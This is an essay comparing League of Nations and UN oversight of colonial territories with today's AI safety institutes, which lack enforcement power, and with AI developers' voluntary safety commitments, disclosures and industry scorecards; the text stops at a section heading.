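# How oversight without enforcement power can change the behaviour of AI developers: the record of the League of Nations mandates and United Nations trust territories

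## Supervisors that could not compel: mandates, trust territories and AI safety institutes

From 1920 the League of Nations supervised the government of territories, called mandates, that the victors of the First World War had taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire. The United Nations took over this task in 1946, calling it trusteeship, and continued until Palau, the last trust territory, became independent in 1994. Both organisations could question the governing states, read complaints, give advice and publish their findings, and the UN could also send inspectors. Neither could fine a governing state, overrule its officials or remove it from a territory.

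Government bodies that test advanced AI models now work under much the same limit. In Britain and the United States, they examine models with their developers' agreement and cannot penalise a developer that later ignores their findings. The colonial record is long, well documented and complete, so it is useful for studying whether a supervisor that cannot punish can still change the behaviour of those it supervises, and how anyone could tell.

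### A compromise between annexation and independence

When the Peace Conference opened in Paris in January 1919, Allied troops already held the German colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. Some Allied governments wanted to keep these territories, especially in the Pacific, and cited their war losses, their security or the good of the inhabitants. Other Allied leaders had promised a peace without annexations. The British Labour Party had gone further, proposing in December 1917 that a future League should itself govern all the colonies of tropical Africa.

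Jan Smuts, the South African general and statesman, published a plan in December 1918 that fell between these positions. The League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945), by P. M. Anker of the League's Mandates Section, recounts its history. Smuts thought mixed international staffs governed badly, and described the usual result as "paralysis tempered by intrigue". He wanted the League to keep final authority and complete power of control over a territory, but to name a single state to run it under a written charter. The inhabitants would have had a right of appeal against gross breaches. Smuts left out the German colonies, whose people he called barbarians. President Woodrow Wilson extended the scheme to them, and the leading Allied powers agreed on an outline on 30 January 1919. The paragraphs on the powers of the League's Council and on a supervising commission were added later.

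The outcome was Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty. Its first paragraph made the well-being and development of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilisation". Later paragraphs required each mandatory power, as the governing states were called, to report annually to the Council, and set up a permanent commission to examine the reports and advise the Council. This checking was new in 1919. In the Berlin Act of 1885 and the Brussels Act of 1890, colonial powers had undertaken to improve the condition of African peoples, but they created no body to check whether they did.

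Article 22 contained no penalty for a power that ignored the advice. The individual mandates provided one legal route. Each mandatory power agreed to go before the Permanent Court of International Justice if another League member disputed its reading of the mandate, but only a state could start such a case. The League also had a weak claim to dismiss a mandatory power, because the Allies had chosen the governing states, in May 1919 for most of the German colonies and in April 1920 for the Ottoman lands.

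How much the compromise conceded to each side varied with the territory. The League of Nations history sets out three classes, which officials knew by letter:

- Class A covered the Ottoman lands. Iraq, under Britain, is an example. The Covenant provisionally recognised these communities as independent nations, and the mandatory power was to advise and assist them until they could stand alone. Iraq joined the League in October 1932 and its mandate ended.
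- Class B covered most of the African territories, such as Tanganyika, also under Britain. Here the mandatory power governed directly but under conditions. It had to suppress the slave trade, confine forced labour to essential public works and pay for it, protect native land rights, and give traders from every League member the same terms as its own.
- Class C covered South West Africa (now Namibia), under South Africa, and the Pacific islands. The mandatory power could govern such a territory under its own laws as an integral part of its own land, with safeguards for the inhabitants and no duty of equal trade.

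A class C mandate was close to annexation, differing mostly in a short list of prohibitions and the duty to report to the League of Nations once a year.

### The Mandates Commission and the Trusteeship Council

Each mandatory power sent its report to the Permanent Mandates Commission, which examined it with a representative of that power present. The Commission then wrote observations for the Council, and the representative could attach a reply. The Council usually adopted the Commission's conclusions and asked the mandatory power to act on them. The League published the reports, observations, replies and minutes, and by 1939 the minutes alone ran to about 8,000 pages.

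The Council appointed the Commission's ten members (nine until 1927, when it added a German) for their personal competence. Most had to come from states without mandates. None could hold a post that made them directly dependent on a government, which excluded serving officials but allowed professors. Retired colonial governors also served, including Frederick Lugard, a former governor-general of Nigeria, who was the British member for many years. The members knew how a colony worked, and few of them objected to colonies in principle.

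On paper, the Commission could neither bind a mandatory power nor address a recommendation to one directly. It had to go through the Council, where Britain and France, which together held most of the mandates, had permanent seats. The Commission also saw itself as a helper. In 1926 it described its task as "one of supervision and of co-operation" and admitted that the two were hard to do at once. It criticised openly only when it thought the case was beyond doubt, and often phrased milder objections as requests for more information.

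The UN Charter of 1945 replaced the Commission's independent experts with governments. The members of the new Trusteeship Council were states, and in its main years half of them were administering authorities, the Charter's term for states that governed trust territories. A Soviet delegate spoke for a government hostile to Western colonial rule and a British delegate for one that practised it, whereas members of the Commission had, at least in principle, represented no government. This made the Council less impartial than the Commission, but also more willing to be blunt.

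The Trusteeship Council also had broader powers and a clearer goal than the League's Permanent Mandates Commission. The United Nations' own summary, *Trusteeship Council*, lists periodic missions to the territories among the Council's powers, alongside the examination of reports and petitions. The Charter made progress towards self-government or independence a goal for every trust territory. The Covenant had explicitly promised an end to tutelage only for the class A communities, although Anker argued that the words "not yet able to stand by themselves" implied an end for all. An inspector in Tanganyika in the 1950s could ask how far the territory had progressed towards the Charter's goal, a question for which a reader of reports in the 1920s had no agreed standard.

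| Tool | League mandates | UN trust territories |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Yes, with a representative of the mandatory power present for questions | Yes, with a representative of the administering authority present for questions |
| Petitions | Written only; inhabitants had to send theirs through the mandatory power | Written or spoken |
| Inspection | None by the Commission; the Council sent special commissions in a few disputes | Visiting missions, normally every three years |
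| Publication | Reports, minutes and observations | Reports, meeting records and mission findings |
| Stated end point | Explicit for class A only | Self-government or independence for all |
| Orders or fines | None | None |

### The AI safety institutes

The British and American governments founded the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. Japan followed in February 2024. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarised a comparison of the three institutes by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who found that all three were governmental, technical and focused on safety. The institutes had very little regulatory authority. They ran tests, did research and helped to write standards.

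At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced a network to link such bodies, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. The US government hosted the first meeting of the network, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco that November. Members share methods and findings, but the network has no authority over companies. Members' powers at home vary considerably. The EU's AI Office is a regulator that can request information from developers and impose sanctions, so it is not one of the supervisors without enforcement power considered here.

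The British body has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no regulator's powers of its own. Its advice goes to ministers and sometimes to the public. On 30 November 2026, the government published a letter from the institute to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, dated the previous day.

Its American counterpart has had three names in three years. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on the commercial potential of AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest change fits an executive order in which President Donald Trump renamed AI "super intelligence"; Dinner (2026),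 in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, described NASA's rush to comply with the order. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As of June 2026 it had no basis in statute, though a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that month to write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

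CAISSI's duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. They also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties seem harder to reconcile than the Mandates Commission's roles as supervisor and helper. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we're not going to regulate it" when he described in May 2025 how the centre would handle an AI model, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

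Neither the British nor the American institute can make a developer hand over a model, fine it for refusing or hold back a release. They differ mainly in money and stability. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the British institute, without saying over how many years. CAISSI has no permanent head. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days, the next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

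CAISSI's reporting line is also unsettled. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report there informally. Critics feared that findings might be softened to suit the industry, while others expected the centre to gain standing and perhaps money. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move there. The Associated Press also found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of particular systems no longer appeared. CAISSI did put out draft guidance for public comment on 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But this was guidance on how to test, not a published result about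 a named company's model, and the Mandates Commission drew most of what influence it had from published criticism of named governments.

These institutes differ from the colonial supervisors in two large ways. The League was better placed in that a mandatory power had a treaty duty to report, whereas an AI developer reports to CAISI or the British institute only if it agrees to. But every AI developer is subject to a government that could pass a law, and nobody had such authority over Britain or France in the 1920s. A company that gives way to a safety institute may be doing so to avoid legislation, and any claim about the power of voluntary oversight has to allow for that.

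### Telling an effect from a coincidence

In his history, Anker credits the Mandates Commission with several changes. In 1922 the Commission objected that the border between Tanganyika and Belgian-run Ruanda-Urundi harmed the local people, and by August 1923 Britain had agreed to transfer the district of Kissaka to the Belgian side. In 1924 the Commission hoped for more spending on public health in Tanganyika, and in 1927 it noted a considerable increase. In 1934 it questioned a decree in French Togoland and the French Cameroons that seemed to breach the rule of equal trade, and a year later the decree was no longer in force.

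The list comes from a League official who was writing while governments were deciding what should replace the mandates. Each item describes a change that followed a comment by the Commission, but some are more convincing than others. The health budget might well have grown over three years without any request from Geneva, and a useful comparison would be British spending in Kenya or Uganda, which the Commission did not supervise. In the border case, Belgium stood to gain a district and had its own reasons to press for it. The decree is the most convincing example because the objection was narrow and the repeal came quickly, though foreign traders harmed by the decree also had strong reasons to complain directly to Paris.

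The kind of change also matters. A change in conduct means that the supervised party acts differently. It might repeal a decree or, if it is an AI developer, delay a model or add a safeguard that it would otherwise have left out. Most people mean this kind of change when they ask whether oversight works, and it is the hardest to establish.

Often a supervised government or company changes only how it justifies what it does. The Mandates Commission sent out questionnaires with headings on labour, land, schools and health, and the annual reports grew steadily fuller in response. But a government could fill in every heading without changing anything in the territory. Likewise, a developer can add pages on government testing to its system card, the report it publishes with a new model, without changing the model or its release date. Written justifications have some value because critics can hold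 a government or company to them, but they should not count as a change in conduct.

Supervision can also change the rules that others accept, even when the supervised party does not change its behaviour. In the early 1930s the Mandates Commission drew up general conditions that a territory had to meet before its mandate could end, and the Council approved them. In 1945 the Charter went further and made self-government or independence a goal of the trusteeship system. AI safety institutes hope to have similar influence through technical standards. Iyer noted an early example, in which Japan modelled its AI guidelines partly on a risk framework from NIST.

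In each case, the supervisor's influence depends on what would have happened without it. France might have repealed the decree anyway. Colonial governments might have come to talk of welfare and trusteeship in any event, as British and French officials were already doing before 1914. War and nationalist pressure alone might have made independence the accepted goal. For AI, the rival explanations include a company's own safety staff, private testers, customers and fear of lawsuits. Comparing a supervised territory with an ordinary colony of the same power gives better evidence than the sequence of events alone. So does conduct that slips back once the supervisor stops looking, and so do private papers in which officials explain to one another why they gave way.

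Private papers are also needed to count the changes that a supervisor's own records miss. A list like Anker's may include changes that the supervisor did not cause, but it also omits any measure that a governor dropped in advance because he did not want to defend it in Geneva. Likewise, outside testers' records won't show a flaw that a developer repairs the week before they arrive, so a historian has to look for it in the developer's files.

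## Annual reports and the questioning of officials

Anker's examples came from the yearly examination of reports, and Britain's report on Palestine for 1923 is a useful illustration of that process. It was Britain's first after the Palestine mandate came into force, and the Mandates Commission spent six meetings on it, compared with two on the French report on Syria and Lebanon in the same session.

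### From the questionnaire to the published minutes

The Commission tried to shape the reports before governments wrote them. In 1921 it drew up questionnaires for the class B and class C mandates, to give the reports a common layout. Some questions were very loose. One asked what measures a government took, "generally speaking", for the moral, social and material welfare of the inhabitants, which any colonial office could answer at length. In 1926 the Commission drew up a new list, meant to replace these questionnaires. According to Anker's study for the League of Nations, the Commission asked in this list roughly how much a government raised from the inhabitants in tax and how much it spent on their welfare. It also asked whether people were pledged as security for debts, and whether the law punished the practice.

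Several of the governments that would have to answer the new list of questions disliked it. Critics said it contained 230 questions, but the MP Captain Wedgwood Benn told the House of Commons that they had reached that figure by counting every question mark (Hansard, 1926). The British government argued in a memorandum that an annual report needed to cover the administration as a whole but not every point in detail, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. Japan found the list somewhat too detailed, and France did not think it necessary. Belgium accepted that the Commission needed wide discretion over what it asked. Benn pointed out that in 1923 Britain's representative in Iraq had been unable to write his report until the questionnaire arrived.

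A government that writes a general account of its rule can choose which facts to include. When it has to answer specific questions, such as the one on the 1926 list about employers' disciplinary powers over their workers, a missing answer is easy to spot.

Britain delivered 100 copies of the Palestine report on 27 June 1924 and a set of maps in September, according to the League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Fifth (Extraordinary) Session of the Commission* (1924). Governments also had to attach the full text of their general laws and administrative decisions, so Commission members could read these themselves instead of relying on an official's summary. At the fifth session, the Commission objected to a French ordinance in Syria that charged a double duty of 30 per cent on goods from countries next to Germany, unless the importer had papers stamped by a French consul. The mandate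 required equal treatment for the trade of all League members. France's representative promised to raise the matter with his government.

Members prepared by dividing up the questionnaire's headings, so that one person followed a subject such as land or schools through all the reports, according to the League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923). They usually discussed a report among themselves before meeting the accredited representative, whom the government sent to answer for it. For Palestine, Britain sent Herbert Samuel, the High Commissioner who governed the territory, and he met the Commission from 28 to 30 October 1924. Members wanted fuller information on Transjordan, the land east of the Jordan that Britain held under the same mandate, and Samuel promised a separate report on it the next year. Members also doubted whether Jewish immigration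 had always matched the economy's capacity, and asked for the immigrants' numbers, origins and occupations.

The Commission wrote its observations after the representative had left. In most of its observations on Palestine, it asked for more information in the next report. It noted that the mandate gave Britain two conflicting duties, to help establish a Jewish national home and to protect the existing population. But it declined to weigh one against the other, because the Council had set both.

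A government that did not reply at once could answer in its next report, as Australia did over New Guinea. In 1923 the Commission asked whether Australia would consider a less restrictive immigration policy there than at home, because it was concerned about the territory's small and possibly shrinking population. Australia replied that the law reflected its settled policy and that local labour was ample. Anker's account ends with this refusal.

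The Council then passed a resolution, usually in gentle language. In September 1922, it sent the Commission's recommendations to the governments and asked them to "be good enough to carry out these recommendations", according to the League's *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923). Publication caused more friction. A New Zealand delegate complained that year that the Commission had addressed its report to the public rather than to the Council. The Commission's chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, replied that the public ought to see the observations, but agreed that the Council should have time to consider them first.

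The Commission's report on the October 1924 session is dated only five days after the session closed. Full minutes took longer, and those of the June 1938 session reached League members on 20 August, according to a League of Nations (1938) paper for the Council. Governments also passed the minutes on to their officials in the territories. But the whole cycle of reporting and questioning was slow. If something went wrong in Palestine in January 1923, Samuel did not have to explain it in Geneva until almost 22 months later.

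### Why the Commission wanted the officials who governed

In 1923 the governments mostly sent people from their capitals and embassies. Britain sent a junior minister, France a senior civil servant from its colonial ministry and Japan a diplomat. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa each sent their High Commissioner in London. These officials could defend a policy but often knew little about a district or clinic beyond what was in the report.

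At its fourth session, in mid-1924, the Commission questioned a representative who was himself the administrator of the territory. This made such a difference that it asked for more representatives like him. In August the Council told the governments that it hoped they would send the officials personally responsible. By October the Commission had examined five of eight reports with people who were helping to run the territory or had done so. In June 1926 it thanked Britain for sending the Chief Secretary of the Palestine administration, according to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Ninth Session* (1926).

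The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Sixteenth Session* (1929) show what questioning an official could add to a written report. Britain's report on Iraq for 1927 had admitted that the Minister of Education could dismiss a teacher by a simple order, and that a law to protect officials, drafted in 1926, had not yet passed. Two years later Valentine Dannevig, the Norwegian member, asked whether anything had changed. Bernard Bourdillon, the British representative, explained that Iraq's ministers had approved the law but the king had withheld his assent because he wanted to purge the civil service by more drastic means. Britain would probably not have put that answer in an annual report, and it came out only because Dannevig followed up an admission in an earlier one.

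The Commission also hoped that officials would take its concerns back to the people they worked with. This was perhaps the best reason to prefer a governor to a diplomat, since a governor who disliked having to defend a practice in Geneva could change it when he returned.

Questioning officials in person had drawbacks. Just after spending three days with the representative of the mandatory power for Palestine, the Commission acknowledged in its observations that there was discontent in the country, but stated that this was "in no way attributable" to him. Members also had little evidence to challenge a confident denial. The League's staff gave them parliamentary debates, newspaper articles and scientific studies, but warned that such material could never be the only basis for action. In 1929 the chairman asked Bourdillon about a *Daily Mail* story that notables in Basra wanted a separate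 territory under direct British control. Bourdillon replied that there was no such movement, and the discussion moved on to the port's budget.

### The reforms that the League credited to the Commission

Anker's list of reforms includes the border, the health budget, the French decree and the treatment of Chinese labourers on Nauru. The minutes and other cases in his study allow a slightly closer test of all four.

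The transfer of Kissaka is the largest change on the list. The Council had sent the Commission's criticism of the frontier to the two governments only "for the information" of each, without asking them to do anything. Yet by July 1923 Theodoli was speaking of its "very satisfactory effect". William Ormsby-Gore's change of job may explain this. He sat on the Commission when it criticised the frontier in 1922, then left to become Britain's Under-Secretary of State for the Colonies. In August 1923 he returned to Geneva as the British representative and discussed the same frontier with his former colleagues. If he had argued for the transfer inside the Colonial Office, the Commission deserves some credit, but more for having educated a future minister than for its power to criticise. His papers and the Colonial Office's files might show whether he did.

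The growth in Tanganyika's health spending looks like weaker evidence of the Commission's influence when compared with what happened in South West Africa. In 1937 the Commission hoped that South Africa would give the territory direct help to improve conditions in the native reserves. The next year it learned that South Africa had decided to stop spending general revenue on improving the reserves, on the ground that the inhabitants should learn to rely on their own exertions. The Commission answered that the inhabitants were too poor to provide their own water supply or medical care. In 1939 it asked again, and also asked whether there was a plan covering several years. These requests were similar to the Commission's request about Tanganyika and more persistent, but the outcome was the opposite. This suggests that Britain's willingness to spend mattered more than the Commission's request.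 At most, the request may have helped officials in Tanganyika who already wanted a larger budget.

In 1929 the Commission noted with satisfaction that Nauru's administration had taken measures to carry out the Commission's suggestions on the treatment of Chinese labourers. This wording ties the measures to the suggestions more closely than in the Tanganyika case, but it is the Commission's own, and Anker does not describe the measures. In September 1922, *Mandated Territories*, a New Zealand newspaper report, had relayed the Commission's worry about labourers on three-year contracts thousands of miles from home. Over the next seven years, employers might have improved conditions for their own reasons, such as the need to keep recruiting in China. It is more plausible that the Commission kept the issue under discussion than that it caused any particular reform.

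The French decree remains the strongest of the four examples. It resembles the Syrian customs case of 1924, in which the Commission could also compare a legal text with a specific rule, and foreign merchants also stood to lose money. Few governments had a comparable interest in a clinic in South West Africa. The annual reports may therefore have protected foreign traders better than the inhabitants, although the Covenant required the reports for the inhabitants' sake.

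Anker's study includes better evidence of cause in a case he leaves off his list. In 1930 Dannevig asked about the marriage of Arab girls under 14 in Palestine. The British representative said there was no problem of the kind found in India, but could not say what the minimum ages were. When she asked again two years later, Arthur Wauchope, by then High Commissioner, replied that the matter had interested him since shortly after he arrived in Palestine, when he learned that a member of the Commission had raised it. He had consulted the heads of the larger religious communities and hoped to act. By 1934 the administration had raised the minimum marriage age for girls to 14, with the religious leaders' approval.

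In this case the official who made the change said where he had got the idea, which is stronger evidence than the sequence of events in the other cases. He was speaking to the Commission, though, and had reason to flatter it. Several women's and children's associations were also pressing for a change, and India and Egypt had recently raised their own minimum ages. Still, Wauchope had learned of the question in Palestine and begun consultations before he came to Geneva. The reform required little of the government and threatened no British interest, and one member of the Commission had been willing to ask about it twice.

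### What the reports left out

In each of these cases the Commission knew enough to ask. It could do much less about facts a government left out, because it made no visits and depended largely on what the government chose to write. Some gaps were obvious. France's report on Syria and Lebanon for 1923–24 did not follow the questionnaire at all and reached Geneva less than a month before the session began. France promised to follow the recommended method the next year.

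Other omissions came to light only because the Commission had another source. Britain's report on Iraq for 1928 did not mention the Bahais, a religious minority whose members the Iraqi authorities had treated unjustly, as Britain admitted. The Commission knew of their case from a petition and had taken it up in late 1928, and the Council had endorsed the Commission's opinion in March 1929. The timing may partly excuse the omission, since the Council acted after the year the report covered. In November 1929 the Spanish member, Leopoldo Palacios, pointed out the gap and asked what Britain had done. Bourdillon replied that the Bahais had refused an offer of money and that talks were continuing. Palacios was not wholly satisfied. In its final observations, the Commission nevertheless welcomed an assurance that such arbitrary action was no longer possible in Iraq, although nobody had yet put the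 original injustice right.

Besides omitting information, officials learned to present whatever they were doing as a service to the inhabitants, which the historian Susan Pedersen calls playing "the mandate game". *A World Made Safe for Empire*, Greenberg's review of her book *The Guardians* (2015), gives the example of Belgium. Its representatives argued that forced labour in Rwanda taught people the discipline they would need for self-rule, though the practice had contributed to famine and deaths. Belgium eventually provided some food relief, which Greenberg counts among the occasional adjustments that governments made to satisfy the Commission. He thinks the Commission's effect on daily life in the territories was depressingly small.

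Belgium's later reports show how a government could impress the Commission without stating anything false. In 1938 the Commission, struck by the social progress it saw in Ruanda-Urundi, asked for a general survey. Belgium replied that yearly soap consumption had risen from 14 tons in 1927 to 270 tons in 1937, that the inhabitants now had at least two good meals a day, and that one chief had a cemented bathroom with an enamelled bath. The Commission thanked Belgium for a statement that let it gauge the development of the past fifteen years. The soap figures may well be correct, but Belgium had chosen what to count, and a reader in Geneva could not learn from them how much labour its officials were still exacting, or on what terms.

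Foreigners suspected concealment most in Japan's Pacific islands, especially of military works, which the mandate prohibited. The Commission never established that Japan had left such works out of its reports, and the suspicion alone is poor evidence that it had. But the Commission was badly placed to find out. For the 1924 examination Japan sent the assistant head of its League bureau in Paris, not an official from the islands. The index to the 1929 minutes lists questions on sugar, taxation, palm trees and Japanese immigration. In 1938, five years after Japan had announced that it was leaving the League, the Commission was still asking about the islanders' manners and customs. Japan could have answered all of these questions truthfully even if it was hiding military works.

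### What the Trusteeship Council kept and changed

Article 88 of the UN Charter settled the earlier dispute over who could set the questions. It required the Trusteeship Council to draw up a questionnaire on the political, economic, social and educational advancement of the inhabitants, and required each administering authority to base its annual report on the questionnaire. A government could still answer badly, but it could no longer argue, as Britain had in 1926, that detailed questions went beyond what the treaty intended.

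The Council also kept the oral examination. According to the United Nations' *Article 87*, a survey of practice in the early 1960s, a special representative of the administering authority opened with a statement on recent developments, and members then put questions to him. But the UN's own staff now prepared for the discussion by writing an "Outline of Conditions" for each territory, which they updated with information from the questioning. The outline then became the factual part of the Council's published report. Members examined the annual report together with petitions and the findings of visiting missions, so the government's account was no longer almost their only source.

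The ruling states gained influence over the drafting of conclusions under the Trusteeship Council. The League's Commission had written its observations after the ruling state's representative left. The Council had a small committee of governments write the first draft of its conclusions. This committee had four members at first and later two. When it had two, one was always an administering authority, though not necessarily the one whose territory was under discussion.

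The Council also could not compel a special representative to attend. At its first session of 1960, no special representatives came from the territories concerned, so 295 petitions went unexamined. The Soviet delegate argued that the Council's petitions committee should have examined them anyway.

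## What AI developers report about safety, and whether they keep their promises

AI developers, like the mandatory powers, report on their conduct mainly in writing. They publish system cards with new models, and safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Developers first published these documents voluntarily, then promised governments that they would publish them. Laws in California and the European Union now require much of the same information.

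### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have staff and outside experts test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They also promised to guard each model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of it, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

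Much of the wording in the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House was vague. Companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and the White House did not define success. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that it also created no way to monitor what companies did afterwards.

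Sixteen companies also promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to publish safety frameworks. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment. In a typical framework, a company names a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, and says how it will test whether a model crosses that threshold and what it will do if one does.

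The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of these to check. By December 2025, twenty companies had promised one and twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) both signed in Seoul, but neither had a framework by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Some of the twelve might have published without the summit, since companies had begun issuing such policies in September 2023.

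System cards are more common than frameworks, but developers decide much of what goes in them. Companies usually report test results, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that they often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how far a model's training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model scored well because of its ability or because it had, in effect, already seen the answers.

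Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, increasingly to automate AI research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that system cards should cover these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI said the outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". A system card published on release day can therefore be accurate about the release but omit the risks the company had already taken during internal use.

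### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had already signed both sets of promises when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to anyone on 25 March 2025. The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it was hard to argue that the model was too minor for the promises to apply. But Google published no safety results. On 3 April the head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card, Google's term for a system card, because the release was "experimental".

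On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported the missing card as an apparent breach of Google's promises. The magazine also asked whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. A Google spokesperson said the company had run its own tests before release, but did not say whether the institute had. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes this exchange in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

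Google published a model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release, when it relabelled essentially the same model a "preview". It did not mention outside testing in the card until 28 April, when it added a reference to "third party external testers". It did not name the testers there or in its later technical reports.

In July the technology secretary received a written question in Parliament about Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with the main developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, of violating its commitments, Fortune (2025) reported. In an open letter published by PauseAI, they asked Google to set a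 timetable for future safety reports. The letter's signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that the AI Security Institute had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5. Google also said that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it, so the British government's testers could not have influenced the launch. Fortune had waited almost five months for an answer to its question.

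PauseAI argued that Google had explicitly broken its promise to explain whether governments took part in testing, and had broken the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. The evidence for the first charge is good. A reporter had asked directly, and Google could have replied in one sentence. The second charge is harder to judge, because Google said it had tested the model internally and no outsider could check the results at the time. Most importantly, by calling a model that anyone could use "experimental", Google in effect decided for itself when its promise to report began to apply.

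Google published the model card a week after Fortune's story and added the sentence about outside testers 19 days after the story. The complaint may have had little influence on the card's publication, since Google had already blamed the card's absence on the "experimental" label and published it when it changed that label. The added sentence was a small change. By mid-2026 Google DeepMind had extended its safety framework to cover internal use of its models. But the Future of Life Institute rated the company's model cards slightly less detailed than the reports of Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of the institute's reviewers noted that the company had no formal audit.

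### What the scores measure

Several groups have tried to score the whole industry. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies kept their promises to the White House, and Wan and colleagues measured how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute asked experts to grade companies' safety practices more broadly.

| | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
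|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 signatories | 13 developers | 9 developers |
| Criteria | 30 yes-or-no items | 100 disclosure items | 37 items in six areas |
| Who chose the criteria | Academic researchers, using the wording of the promises | Academic researchers, with outside review | The institute; seven experts it selected gave the grades |
| Main evidence | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | Reports by companies, or researchers' searches where there was none | Public material, test results and a survey, to June 2026 |
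| Result | Average 53%; Apple 13%, OpenAI 83% | Average 41 out of 100; xAI and Midjourney 14, IBM 95 | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if it had published evidence of keeping that part of a promise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. This method can make a company look worse than it is, because only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it got no points for doing so.

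The same method can also make a company look better than it is. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-made images and audio so that people can recognise them, but companies that made no such models received the points automatically. For the security of weights, the study's summary gives an average of 17 per cent and its table of scores gives 23. The six-point difference comes from Palantir, which the study lists among the companies with zero but gives full marks in the table.

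None of this shows that the promises changed what the companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises were a better fit for the early signatories' existing business practices. They recommended that companies report what they had done differently because of a promise. That would be the most useful information, and only the companies can supply it.

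The Foundation Model Transparency Index has run since 2023, but the trend in its scores is misleading because its methods have changed. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published, but in 2024 they asked companies to fill in reports. In 2025 they rewrote the criteria, added companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), demanded more for several items. Some of the fall may therefore come from stricter criteria. The decline in disclosure is clearer in a few cases. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

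The rise in 2024 may be more informative about oversight than the fall that followed. When the researchers, who had no power over the companies, sent them a standard set of questions, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items each. The League's questionnaires had a similar effect on annual reports, and in both cases the effect was on what the supervised party wrote.

Companies earn points on this index for disclosing data sources, energy use and the pay of data workers, as well as risks, so a high score does not show that a company acts safely. In principle, a company could earn full marks by frankly describing a dangerous model. Two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both the index and the White House study, so neither independently confirms the other.

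The Future of Life Institute comes closest to grading conduct, because its criteria include models' results on safety tests and companies' handling of serious incidents. But it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Companies can also earn credit for political positions or courtesy, such as endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence or answering the institute's own survey. The failing grades probably identify companies that do little safety work, or at least show little, but the difference between a C and a C+ is much less informative.

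### Promises that companies rewrote
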